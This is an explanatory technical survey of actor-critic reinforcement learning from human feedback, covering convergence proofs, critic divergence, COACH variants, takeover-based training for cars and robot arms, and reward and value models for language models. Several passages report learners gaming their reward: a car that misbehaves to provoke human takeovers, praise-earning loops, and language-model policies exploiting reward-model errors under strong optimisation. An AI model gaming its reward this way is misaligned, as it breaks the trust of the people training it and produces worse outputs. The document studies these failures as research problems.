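Practical programs seldom let the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's go to zero. Di Castro, Volkinshtein and Meir prove in *Temporal Difference Based Actor Critic Learning* that, even without this, an actor-critic method can keep its gradient below a small limit, though the gradient need not reach zero. The critic still learns faster, with a step size that is a fixed multiple of the actor's, and a smaller limit requires a larger multiple. The proof covers a tabular critic that updates in batches. *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm* gives a related result for online learning, where the algorithm's settings again control how close the policy gets to a local optimum.

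Di Castro and colleagues used a simulated maze with 36 states to compare a learned critic with one that supplied the exact TD errors of the best policy. They conclude from 25 runs that precise value estimates and a good representation of the state both matter.

The critic doesn't always have to learn faster than the actor. In *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024), the actor learns faster, so it has nearly found the best response to the current critic before the critic changes. This version needed half the training time of the usual one in two test environments. In both arrangements, one component changes slowly enough for the other to keep up.

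These older results describe where learning ends up, but not how long it takes. Newer analyses bound the number of steps needed to get within a tolerance ε. According to *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026), the bound grows as ε^−2.5 in a 2022 analysis of a two-timescale method and as ε^−2 in a 2023 analysis of a single-timescale method, both up to logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by about 5.7 in the first case and by four in the second. Such proofs are difficult because the actor learns from an imprecise critic while the critic tracks a changing policy, as *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2024) explains.

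In some papers the tolerance limits the size of the gradient, and in others it limits the distance from the best possible return, which is a much stronger guarantee. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) proves the stronger guarantee at the ε^−2 rate, for a critic with a separate table entry for every state and action. Hamza and Chen criticise earlier proofs for assuming that every policy the algorithm produces will explore well, since those policies are what the proof is about. They assume only that some policy could get from any state to any other, and they collect the data with a separate policy that tries every action.

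These rates can't be used to calculate how many key presses a trainer would need, because their constant factors are unknown and can be enormous. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* also points out that most finite-time papers don't prove that the algorithm stays stable and converges with probability 1.

### How a critic can diverge

A critic with limited features may never become accurate, but its weights usually settle. The weights can grow without limit only when bootstrapping and function approximation are combined with data that don't match the policy being evaluated. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, and Rawat treats it as the central challenge in the theory of the field.

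A critic with a single weight w is enough to show how it happens. It predicts w for a first state and 2w for a second, and the learner always moves from the first to the second. All rewards are zero, so w = 0 would be exactly right. With γ = 0.9, an update in the first state gives

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

With a step size of 0.1, the update changes w to 1.08w. This raises the prediction for the second state more than the prediction for the first, so the next error is larger. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value.

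If the learner follows its policy to the end, it also leaves the second state. If the episode ends there, δ = −2w and the update multiplies w by 0.6. One visit to each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so w shrinks toward zero with repeated visits. It grows only if the critic updates at least seven times in the first state for every update in the second. That can't happen here with data from the current policy, because every visit to the first state leads to a visit to the second. As Bhatnagar and colleagues note, a linear critic is guaranteed to converge if states appear in its data in the same proportions as the policy visits them.

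Removing any one of the three causes stops the growth. With γ = 0, the target no longer contains w. If the values are stored in a table, an update in the first state doesn't change the value of the second. TAMER doesn't bootstrap and COACH has no critic, so neither can fail this way. Deep TAMER can't either, even though it keeps training on old feedback. A critic that predicts future feedback can fail this way if it replays old data or learns from stretches in which a person took over the controls.

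Human feedback can also create the mismatch less visibly. TAMER skips its update when the trainer is silent, which is safe for a critic that predicts only the immediate signal. Suppose the critic above did the same, and the trainer usually commented in the first state but hardly ever in the second. Nearly all the updates would then happen in the first state, even though the learner was following its own policy, and w would grow. Recording silence as zero keeps the updates in proportion to the learner's visits to each state, but silence can then act as a punishment. This follows from the arithmetic, and none of the studies described so far tested it.

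A common correction for off-policy data uses the same kind of probability ratio as Deep COACH but applies it to the next prediction. If the next action has a probability of 0.9 under the current policy and 0.1 under the one that collected the data, the ratio is 9, and with γ = 0.9 the next prediction is multiplied by 8.1 in δ. This is why Hamza and Chen have to allow for critic estimates with no fixed limit. They also analyse a version that averages the next prediction over all the actions the current policy might take, which avoids the ratio but takes more computation. Both results are for critics stored as tables, so they don't show that either version would stop a critic with shared features from diverging.

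### What changes when a person supplies the reward

The theorems also make assumptions about the reward that a trainer can break. The first is that the same action in the same state always draws its reward from the same distribution. A trainer whose standards rise over an hour breaks this assumption, and the shrinking step sizes that the proofs require make the problem worse. For example, if a critic averages all the signals it has received for a state, and the trainer's average signal changes after 1,000 of them, the critic needs another 1,000 to move halfway to the new average. With a constant step size, the critic follows the change much sooner, but its estimate never stops fluctuating.

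If the signal depends on the current policy, a slowly changing actor also means a slowly changing signal, and a faster critic can still track it. It is less clear what the actor is then improving, because the policy gradient theorem assumes that changing θ leaves the reward function unchanged. With policy-dependent feedback, the usual update ignores the effect of θ on the trainer's feedback. This omission can even help. If the signal is exactly the advantage, its expected total is zero for every policy, so its full gradient is zero, but the usual update still improves performance on the task. With other kinds of dependence, improvement isn't guaranteed. Shah and colleagues raise the same issue for Q-learning, where the policy and the feedback affect each other and so have to converge together. They suspect that carefully lowering the learning rate would help but leave the question open.

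Proofs also assume that rewards are bounded. This is the easiest condition for a trainer to meet, because a key press is worth +0.5 or −0.5 however careless the person is. If the signal at each step stays within that range, no correct value can exceed 0.5/(1−γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.99. A critic that predicts 80 must be wrong, so comparing predictions with this limit is a simple way to check for divergence.

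Whether mistakes average out matters more. If a trainer presses the wrong key one time in five, regardless of the situation, a signal that should average +0.5 averages +0.3 and one that should average −0.5 averages −0.3. The critic's values shrink toward zero but keep their order. If mistakes are more common after some actions than others, for instance when the trainer reacts late to fast movements, the critic learns a consistently wrong value and the actor acts on it.

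Mistakes that come in runs are also harder to average out than isolated ones. *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) splits the expected error of such a critic into a part that decays exponentially, a part due to noise, and a part due to the samples coming from one trajectory, where each state depends on the last. A trainer who is irritable for five minutes adds another dependence, because the mood affects every signal in that period but isn't part of the learner's state.

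People are least able to meet the condition that every state receives enough feedback. With signals of ±0.5, it can take 100 key presses to estimate the average signal in one state to within about 0.05. The 30-square maze that Knox and Stone used could therefore need 3,000 presses, and more if the critic must also distinguish between actions. The most active trainers in the simulated Nao study gave a little over 400 in a run. Sharing features between states reduces the amount of feedback needed, but it also makes permanent errors and divergence possible.

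The shortage of data on unlikely actions gets worse as the actor becomes more certain. The actor takes an action with a probability of 0.001 about once in a thousand visits to a state, so the critic learns almost nothing new about where that action leads. The separate exploring policy in Hamza and Chen's method would solve this, but a prosthetic arm would then have to keep making random movements while someone wore it.

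### E-COACH and three kinds of feedback

Since a learned critic needs so much, it is worth asking what can be proved without one. Shah and colleagues analyse COACH for the three kinds of trainer already mentioned, who give immediate rewards, right-or-wrong marks or exact advantages. In every case the trainer is perfectly consistent. They propose a variant, E-COACH (the E stands for "episodic"), which sets the trace to zero at the start of an episode and then at each step t applies

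e ← e + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α γ^t e h

Unlike the trace in COACH, this one doesn't fade, and the factor γ^t gives later signals less weight.

For the reward-giving trainer, the proof is a matter of regrouping. Each signal updates the policy through all the actions before it, so each action collects all the signals after it. Adding up the updates over an episode gives

Σ γ^t ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (hₜ + γhₜ₊₁ + γ²hₜ₊₂ + …)

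The sum in brackets is the discounted return from step t, so on average the total is the policy gradient, as in REINFORCE, a standard method that uses observed returns and has no critic. This holds exactly when the policy stays fixed during the episode. E-COACH changes the policy at every step, so the step size has to be small.

In the paper, "converges" means that the method reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy isn't locally optimal. This follows from known results because the expected update points along the policy gradient. The proof gives no rate of convergence.

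The theorem for advantages holds because later advantages average to zero, so in expectation each action is weighted only by its own advantage. The later signals still add noise, so a trace that never fades is a drawback when the trainer gives advantages. E-COACH uses such a trace anyway to handle a trainer who gives immediate rewards. The expected update is linear in the feedback h, so E-COACH also handles a trainer who mixes rewards and advantages in fixed proportions.

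The argument for a trainer who gives right-or-wrong feedback is weaker. Shah and colleagues first prove that learning from a substitute reward leads to little loss in the real task under two conditions. Every policy that is optimal for the substitute must also be optimal for the real task, and E-COACH must find a policy close to such an optimum. But they assume the second condition, and in their first theorem they prove only that E-COACH reaches a local optimum or a saddle point.

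The theorem's bound on the loss is also wrong as stated. Let D be the distance between the learned and optimal policies, measured by adding up the differences in their action probabilities over the states the optimal policy visits, with later visits discounted. The theorem bounds the loss by W × D, where W is the largest absolute value any policy can have at the start state, but the proof uses W as a bound on action values in every state.

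The bound fails in a small example. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the learner takes two forced steps before choosing between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, after which the episode ends. The best value at the start is 0.25, so W = 0.25, but the good action is worth 1 when the learner chooses. If the learned policy picks the bad action with probability p, it loses 0.25p. The distance D is 0.25 × 2p = 0.5p, so the theorem allows a loss of only 0.125p. Redefining W as the largest absolute action value anywhere in the task repairs the proof. The loss still goes to zero as the learned policy approaches the optimal one.

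The argument that extends this theorem to right-or-wrong feedback also has a gap, because it assumes that the feedback continues forever. Shah and colleagues argue that a learner maximises its total feedback by matching the target policy at every step, since this earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on without end. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the positive-circuits problem returns. In the earlier example with a goal four steps away, finishing earns about 3.9 at γ = 0.99, while stepping forward and back forever earns 1/(1−γ²), or about 50, although every second step is wrong. A trainer who gives advantages plus a little extra praise at every step creates the same incentive, because E-COACH adds up the extra praise until the episode ends. COACH with λ = 0 would cancel the extra praise as a baseline.

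Shah and colleagues use a five-state task to show how the original COACH can go wrong. From the middle state, going left has a return of 4 + 10γ and going right has a return of 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH's update doesn't include γ. With λ = 0.95, the value MacGlashan and colleagues used for ordinary key presses, it values going left at 13.5, so it goes left even when γ is 0.5 and the true return is only 9.

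The example is valid, but setting λ equal to γ would fix the problem, because a fading trace discounts later signals in the same way. λ can't replace the factor γ^t, which weights early decisions more heavily than late ones. This weighting matters when the policy has too few parameters to act well in every state and must trade one state against another. But for a robot with γ = 0.99 and 33 milliseconds per step, the factor falls to 1 percent after about 15 seconds, so later feedback would hardly count until the next episode began.

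In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 150 episodes for each pairing of algorithm and feedback, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER failed with immediate rewards, as expected of a myopic learner, and had difficulty with advantages. Q-learning succeeded with right-or-wrong feedback, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues found loops, so the outcome probably depends on details such as the discount factor. The simulated trainers gave feedback on every step, without delay or error.

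## Critics trained on interventions, continuous ratings and comparisons

The prosthetic arm's actor learned only from whether the action it tried turned out better than predicted. When the action is a number, such as a force or a steering angle, a critic that learns Q(s,a) can give the actor more information, because the slope of Q with respect to the action shows which way to change the action to raise the predicted value.

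The actor in such methods is often a function μ(s) that outputs a single action. Its update follows from the chain rule:

θ ← θ + α ∇ₐQ(s,a) ∇μ(s), with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s)

Suppose in some state Q(s,a) = 5 − (a − 3)², so the best force is 3, and the actor outputs 2. The slope of Q at a = 2 is 2, so if θ is the force itself and α = 0.1, the output moves from 2 to 2.2. The critic still learns from its TD error, but this error affects the actor only by changing the shape of Q. If every value of Q were 100 too high, the actor's update would be the same.

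Small prediction errors can do more harm here than large ones if they change the critic's slope. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(300a) to the critic above changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but the ripple's slope varies between −3 and +3, which is enough to reverse the true slope of 2. Real critics seldom have such regular errors, but they have data only for actions that the learner or a person took, so their slope elsewhere is a guess.

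### The continuous version of Deep TAMER

The simplest case with human feedback sets γ to 0. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, built a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, since the original could only compare a fixed set of them. The critic F(s,a) predicts the trainer's feedback f, and the actor A(s) outputs the action that it expects the trainer to like best:

critic's loss = |F(s,a) − f|

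actor's loss = −F(s,A(s))

Minimising −F is the same as climbing the slope of F. *Algorithm Example*, a documentation page for the CREW research platform, adds the two losses into one expression:

L = |F(s,A(s)) − f| − F(s,A(s))

If both networks were trained on this whole expression, the critic would not learn to predict the feedback accurately. When F is below f, raising F reduces both terms, so training raises F. When F is above f, F cancels out and L equals −f whatever F is. For example, if the trainer gives −1, predictions of −1 and +5 both have a loss of 1, so training would not correct the +5. With a squared error, the critic's predictions would settle half a point too high. The error term would also push the actor toward actions whose predicted rating matches f, even when f is a punishment. The program must therefore freeze the critic while the actor's term changes θ, and freeze the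 actor while the critic is fitted to the feedback.

*Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Sheidlower, Short and Moore, 2022) had already combined two actor-critic learners to handle continuous actions. One learned from a teacher's +1 and −1 signals and the other from the environment's reward, and the robot performed a weighted average of their actions. In a simulated ball-pushing task, this method reached a 50 percent success rate in about 25 minutes and did much better than the other methods. In a two-legged walking task, it learned fast at first, but some conventional algorithms overtook it. All the teachers were programs with fixed rules. Sheidlower and colleagues suspect that this caused the later slowdown, because the teacher praised almost everything once the walker moved forward steadily.

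### Takeovers as labels

A trainer who can do the task can show the right action instead of marking the wrong one. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, had people watch a simulated car and hold down a button to take over whenever it drove badly. During a takeover, the program records the person's action, a_h, and the action the learner would have taken, a_n. Only the person's action reaches the car. The critic then learns to give the person's action a value of +1 and the rejected one a value of −1:

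label loss = (Q(s,a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_n) + 1)²

Most of the driving has no such labels. For every recorded step, with or without a takeover, the critic also minimises a TD loss that contains no reward:

TD loss = (Q(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′))²

For continuous actions, the loss uses the Q-value of the actor's chosen action instead of the maximum over all actions. A critic that predicts 0 everywhere would minimize this loss on its own, but it would not fit the labels. If γ is 0.99, the critic learns a value of 0.99 for a step that leads to a state with value +1, and about 0.90 for a step ten earlier. The actor is trained by gradient ascent on the resulting Q.

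The −1 labels spread much less, because the TD loss uses the value of the best action in the next state. Once the actor has learned how the person recovers from danger, a step that leads into danger has a value of about 0.99, the same as a step that leads somewhere safe. The car therefore learns from the labels how to recover from danger more directly than how to avoid it.

The −1 for a rejected action cannot be used as a reward, because computing the TD error requires knowing what happened after the action, and nobody knows what that action would have led to. That leaves only the +1 for the person's actions. When Peng and colleagues used that as the reward, the learner kept misbehaving because it earned more reward when the person took over.

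Peng and colleagues tested the method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), in several driving simulators and a grid world. The table gives their results for MetaDrive, a simulator with heavy traffic. The person drove with a keyboard, and the test used roads the learner had not seen. Behaviour cloning copies recorded human driving. HG-DAgger copies the person's actions during takeovers, and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) also learns from the rest of the driving but gives takeovers more weight. HACO shares control in much the same way as PVP but has a randomised policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from a programmed reward without human help.

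| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | none online | 7% |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 82% |

The person's own success rate was 97 percent. With a gamepad, 37,000 steps took about an hour, so 14,600 steps amount to roughly 24 minutes of human control. SAC crashed about 2,760 times in training, compared with 77 for PVP. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes with 1,200 human steps. In the CARLA simulator, it reached 73 percent success, compared with 60 percent for IWR.

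Turning off the TD loss cut PVP's success rate in MetaDrive from 86 to 22 percent, the clearest evidence that spreading the labels matters. Fixed labels also limit how large the values grow. A related loss that only pushed the two actions' values apart, with no target for either, had a 27 percent success rate in CARLA, and the predicted values grew much larger. A randomised version of the PVP policy succeeded 20 percent of the time in CARLA, and the people supervising it complained that the car swerved too suddenly for them to respond.

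PVP's lead over the other takeover methods is large, but Peng and colleagues could run those methods only a few times because each run needed a person. They also report results from the best saved version in each run, which inflates every method's results. PVP assumes the person stays attentive and always drives well, and they found that poor demonstrations damage learning.

### Takeovers as penalties

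People often notice a mistake without knowing the best way to correct it. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a crash shows that something went wrong, but hard braking isn't how the car should have handled the situation. PVP would label the braking +1. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses only the fact that the driver stepped in. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0.

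RLPD, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, then learns from all the data, including the person's actions during the takeover. With γ = 0.9, an action five steps before the penalised one has a value of about −0.59 if the same events always follow. The critic in effect predicts interventions, and the actor learns to avoid the situations that lead to them.

The best possible return is zero, so the learner can't gain reward by provoking the person, as it did when takeovers earned +1, or by repeating a loop of actions that earns praise. But a robot that stands still also gets zero if nobody objects, so the operator has to step in when the robot stalls as well as when it makes a mistake.

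In simulation, Luo and colleagues gave each artificial operator a policy for acting and a separate value function for judging the learner. The operator usually stepped in when the value function gave its action a clearly higher value than the learner's. For a walking task, they used an operator whose own policy scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert level. RLIF reached 103, while the best of four variants of DAgger reached 20. DAgger is the family of imitation methods that includes HG-DAgger. When the operator stepped in at random, RLIF reached only 19.

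Nearly all of RLIF's success in this test therefore came from the timing of the interventions. The comparison also favours RLIF, because its operator had a good judge to decide when to step in, while the DAgger operators stepped in at random or when the learner's action differed too much from their own. RLIF did worse when the judge was worse. With the best operator on the walking task, one DAgger variant scored 112.7 and RLIF 109.0, although Luo and colleagues say that RLIF beats DAgger consistently.

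The RLIF paper also proves an upper bound on how far RLIF falls short of the best possible return. The bound depends on the better of two policies, the operator's own and the one behind the operator's judgement, whereas the matching bound for DAgger depends only on the operator's own. The paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall on any particular task, so the proof doesn't establish this conclusion.

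In the real-world test, an expert operator used a 3D mouse to correct a robot arm that learned from camera images. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm succeeded every time at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 percent of the time after seven rounds.

### Continuous ratings

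Not every trainer can take over the controls, and a person who can only judge can still give more than a plus or a minus. In the main GUIDE experiment, people moved a mouse pointer over a scale from bad to good while they watched the learner, which gave a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. The program shifted the ratings back in time by a constant delay of one or two seconds, depending on the task. It then added them to the environment's reward:

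r = human rating + environment reward

DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, learned Q from this sum with γ = 0.99 and adjusted its actor in the direction that increased Q. Meanwhile, a separate network learned to predict the person's ratings from the state and action. After ten minutes the person stopped rating, and this network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes of training.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks and paid each of them $20 per session. The three tasks were a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek. All used images as input, and the learner saw the mazes only as it explored them. The comparison methods were DDPG and SAC, trained on the environment's reward alone, and the continuous version of Deep TAMER, given the same amount of human time.

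In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the two maze tasks, the 15 people with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests trained GUIDE learners whose success rates were up to 30 percent higher than DDPG's and 50 percent higher than Deep TAMER's. GUIDE matched the conventional learners in half the time. Across all 50 people, it still clearly beat DDPG, and it beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. After two minutes of ratings, its learners also explored the maze more efficiently than those trained with DDPG alone.

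The GUIDE study used 50 newcomers as trainers, so it is much stronger evidence about ordinary people than studies in which the authors trained the robot. But it doesn't show which part of GUIDE helped. GUIDE looked further ahead than Deep TAMER, also received the environment's reward, and used continuous ratings instead of separate good and bad signals, and any of these could explain the difference.

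GUIDE is a form of reward shaping, the approach that collapsed in Mountain Car, and its γ of 0.99 is in the range where praise tends to create loops. The maze tasks reduce this risk because each step subtracts 1 point and the rating is never above 1, so no step before the goal can earn more than zero in total. Reaching the treasure adds 10, so wandering can't beat finishing, however generous the trainer is. A task without such a time penalty would be a harder test of GUIDE.

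Like TAMER, the stand-in for the trainer assumes that the trainer's standards stay fixed. If people become stricter as the learner improves, the stand-in learns a mixture of their early and late ratings. In their follow-up to GUIDE, Ji and Chen turned the ratings into comparisons between stretches of behaviour. When a person rates both stretches by the same standard, the strictness of that standard does not affect the comparison.

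### Fitting Q directly to comparisons

A person can also compare two short clips directly and pick the better one. The usual method trains a reward model on these choices and then trains a critic on the model's output. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, leave out the reward model. They take the equation that defines Q from the reward and the value of the next state, called the Bellman equation, and solve it for the reward:

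r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

For a fixed policy, each Q function corresponds to exactly one reward function. A critic therefore already contains a reward model and can learn from comparisons.

The link to the person's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer clips with a higher total reward, but not every time. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the probability of choosing the first is

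P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

For example, suppose two clips each last one step and γ = 0.9. In clip 1, Q is 5 and the next state's value is 4, so the implied reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. In clip 2, Q is 6 and the next state's value is 6, so the implied reward is 6 − 5.4 = 0.6. Although clip 2 has the higher Q, clip 1 has the higher implied reward, so the critic predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. If the person chooses clip 2, training raises its Q and lowers clip 1's. The reward is unknown, unlike in an ordinary TD update, and training adjusts Q until the implied rewards fit the person's choices.

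V must be the value function of a good policy for the task, so the program alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons and improving V with a standard algorithm for learning from recorded data. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the choices between clips of equal length, but it changes Q by 100 times that amount at γ = 0.99, so the values could grow without limit. A penalty on the square of the implied rewards prevents this. Without the penalty, scores fell from 74 to 10 on a hopping task and from 58 to 14 on a task where a robot had to pick up and place a can.

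Here the actor imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those with a high advantage, instead of following the gradient of Q. This keeps the actor close to actions for which the critic has data.

Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on eight datasets covering simulated walking, hopping and object handling, each with 100 or 500 comparisons supplied by people. They compared it with several reward models, each followed by the same learning algorithm. They report that it did as well as or better than their own version of a standard reward model on six datasets, counting scores within about 5 percent as equal. It was strictly better on two, and its average over all eight was 79, compared with 84 for that reward model. The method matched the average of the Preference Transformer, a reward model whose full system has over ten times as many parameters, and its results varied least between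 runs.

Simplicity and consistency are therefore stronger reasons than performance for dropping the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh add that training can be less stable without one, because the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. When a task has only one step, and so no next state, one version of their method becomes Direct Preference Optimization, which trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model.

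### Value functions for household and factory robots

In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. The training method, RECAP, repeats three steps.

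1. The robot attempts the task many times. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over by remote control to correct it.
2. A second, smaller network learns to predict from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and failure adds a large penalty.
3. The policy trains on all the data, with an extra line of text that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, the program sets this line to "positive".

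The critic fits observed outcomes without bootstrapping, so it can't diverge in the way that off-policy TD learning can. The program does use a TD error to label actions. Suppose the critic predicts 100 more steps, the robot works for 50, and the critic then predicts 40. The advantage, a TD error over 50 steps, is −50 − 40 + 100 = +10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. The program labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task.

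Amin and colleagues chose this design because their policy generates movements from random noise and has no simple formula for log π, which the policy gradient requires. Training with the extra line of text is ordinary supervised learning, and it can use both bad and good attempts.

Training required considerable human effort. Pre-training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. People then demonstrated each task, judged the attempts, made corrections and reset the scene. For box assembly, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, each round had 300 attempts and no corrections.

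RECAP more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved failures, compared with the same model after it had only imitated demonstrations of the task. Success rates were above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. The improvement over imitation combines the effects of extra data, corrections and the critic. The T-shirt test separates these effects better because it used no corrections, and successes per hour still rose by 50 percent. In another test without corrections, the robot learned from two rounds of 600 attempts to fold a shirt with its collar facing up 97 percent of the time.

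Amin and colleagues also trained the policy on the T-shirt data in two other ways. One imitates actions in proportion to their advantage, and the other is PPO, a version of the policy gradient. Both did far worse than RECAP and hardly improved on imitation. PPO works best with fresh data from the current policy, so this test is weak evidence of how well it would do with such data.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops. Its critic learns from the robot's own attempts, remote-controlled demonstrations and human corrections, and takes only the camera images and the instruction as input. Both systems mark every human correction as positive, whatever the critic estimates, so if an operator makes a mistake while correcting the robot, the policy learns it as good behaviour. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even expert operators can't guarantee corrections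 of consistent quality.

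## The value model in training language models from human preferences

People can usually tell whether a robot has folded a shirt, but a summary or a chatbot's answer rarely succeeds or fails so clearly. Developers of language models therefore ask people which of several outputs is better. The critic, known in this field as the value model, learns from those choices indirectly, through four steps.

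1. People compare finished outputs written for the same prompt.
2. A reward model learns from the comparisons to give any finished output a score.
3. The language model, which is the actor, writes new outputs, and the reward model scores them.
4. The value model learns to predict that score from each unfinished output.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this chain to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, including rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, each model wrote 256,000 outputs for about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model, not a person, scored them.

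A trainer who presses a key is reacting to a particular moment, but a person who picks the better of two summaries doesn't say which words made it better. The value model has to learn this from the rewards that outputs with similar beginnings receive.

### Fitting the reward model

The Bradley–Terry model, which Hejna and Sadigh applied to clips of robot behaviour, is also the usual basis for reward models. In the derivation given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each output has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and a judge chooses output i over output j with probability

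P = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If we write each strength as e^R, where the score R can be any number, this becomes the formula used for the robot clips, P = σ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

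For a prompt x, let y_w be the output that the person preferred and y_l the other one. The reward model R(x,y) minimises

L = −log σ( R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l) )

Suppose the model scores two summaries 1.5 and −0.5. The difference is 2, so the model gives the first summary an 88 percent chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.13 if the person chooses the first summary and 2.13 if they choose the second. The less likely choice also produces a larger update, because the gradient for each score is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

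When people disagree, the fitted scores move closer together. If 70 of 100 people prefer the first summary, the loss is smallest when its score exceeds the other's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each output appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting and saved computation.

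Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine which score counts as zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. When a trainer gives rewards by key press, generous rewards can give the agent a reason to prolong an episode. Here each output gets exactly one score, so a constant bonus doesn't reward the policy for writing more.

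### Errors that the value model inherits

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. Much of the remaining error is therefore ordinary disagreement among labelers. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit them.

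*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports one such error from an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people chose the edited version about 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 63 to 66 percent of the time (the main text and the appendix give different figures). The reward model did not have this weakness when the edit made the summary longer.

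They also trained a series of policies that optimised the score more and more strongly, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences.

The value model can mispredict the reward model's score, an error that each newly scored output helps to correct. The score itself can also be wrong, and more reinforcement learning can't correct this because it adds no new human judgements. For example, if the policy drifts toward padded summaries that the reward model overrates, the value model learns to predict their high scores, so its predictions can get more accurate while the summaries get worse.

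Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs can correct the reward model. Both projects did some of this, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of outputs from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

To apply an actor-critic method, researchers treat writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. The action is the next token, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The new state is the old state plus that token, and the episode ends when the policy produces a special end-of-output token. The discount factor γ is usually 1.

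The reward at each token is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

r = −β log [ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

Here π₀ is the language model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the last token, the reward also includes the score R(x,y). Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4, choosing that token lowers the reward by 0.02 × log 4, or about 0.028. If the policy has instead made a token four times less likely, choosing it raises the reward by the same amount. Averaged over the policy's own choices, however, the penalty is never negative.

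Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

The value of an unfinished text is the expected final score minus the expected penalties still to come. This differs from the score the reward model would give the same text. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy has so far written "Not Sydney". As a finished answer, this is poor and should get a low score. But its value is high if the policy nearly always goes on to name Canberra, and low if it often names Melbourne. The value of these two words therefore changes as the policy learns, even though the reward model stays fixed.

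Text is in one respect easier for a critic than robot control, because the choice of token completely determines the next state. A robot's next state depends partly on chance, which adds noise to the TD error. With text, the TD error equals the advantage if V is exact. Advantage estimates look more than one token ahead because a learned V is never exact.

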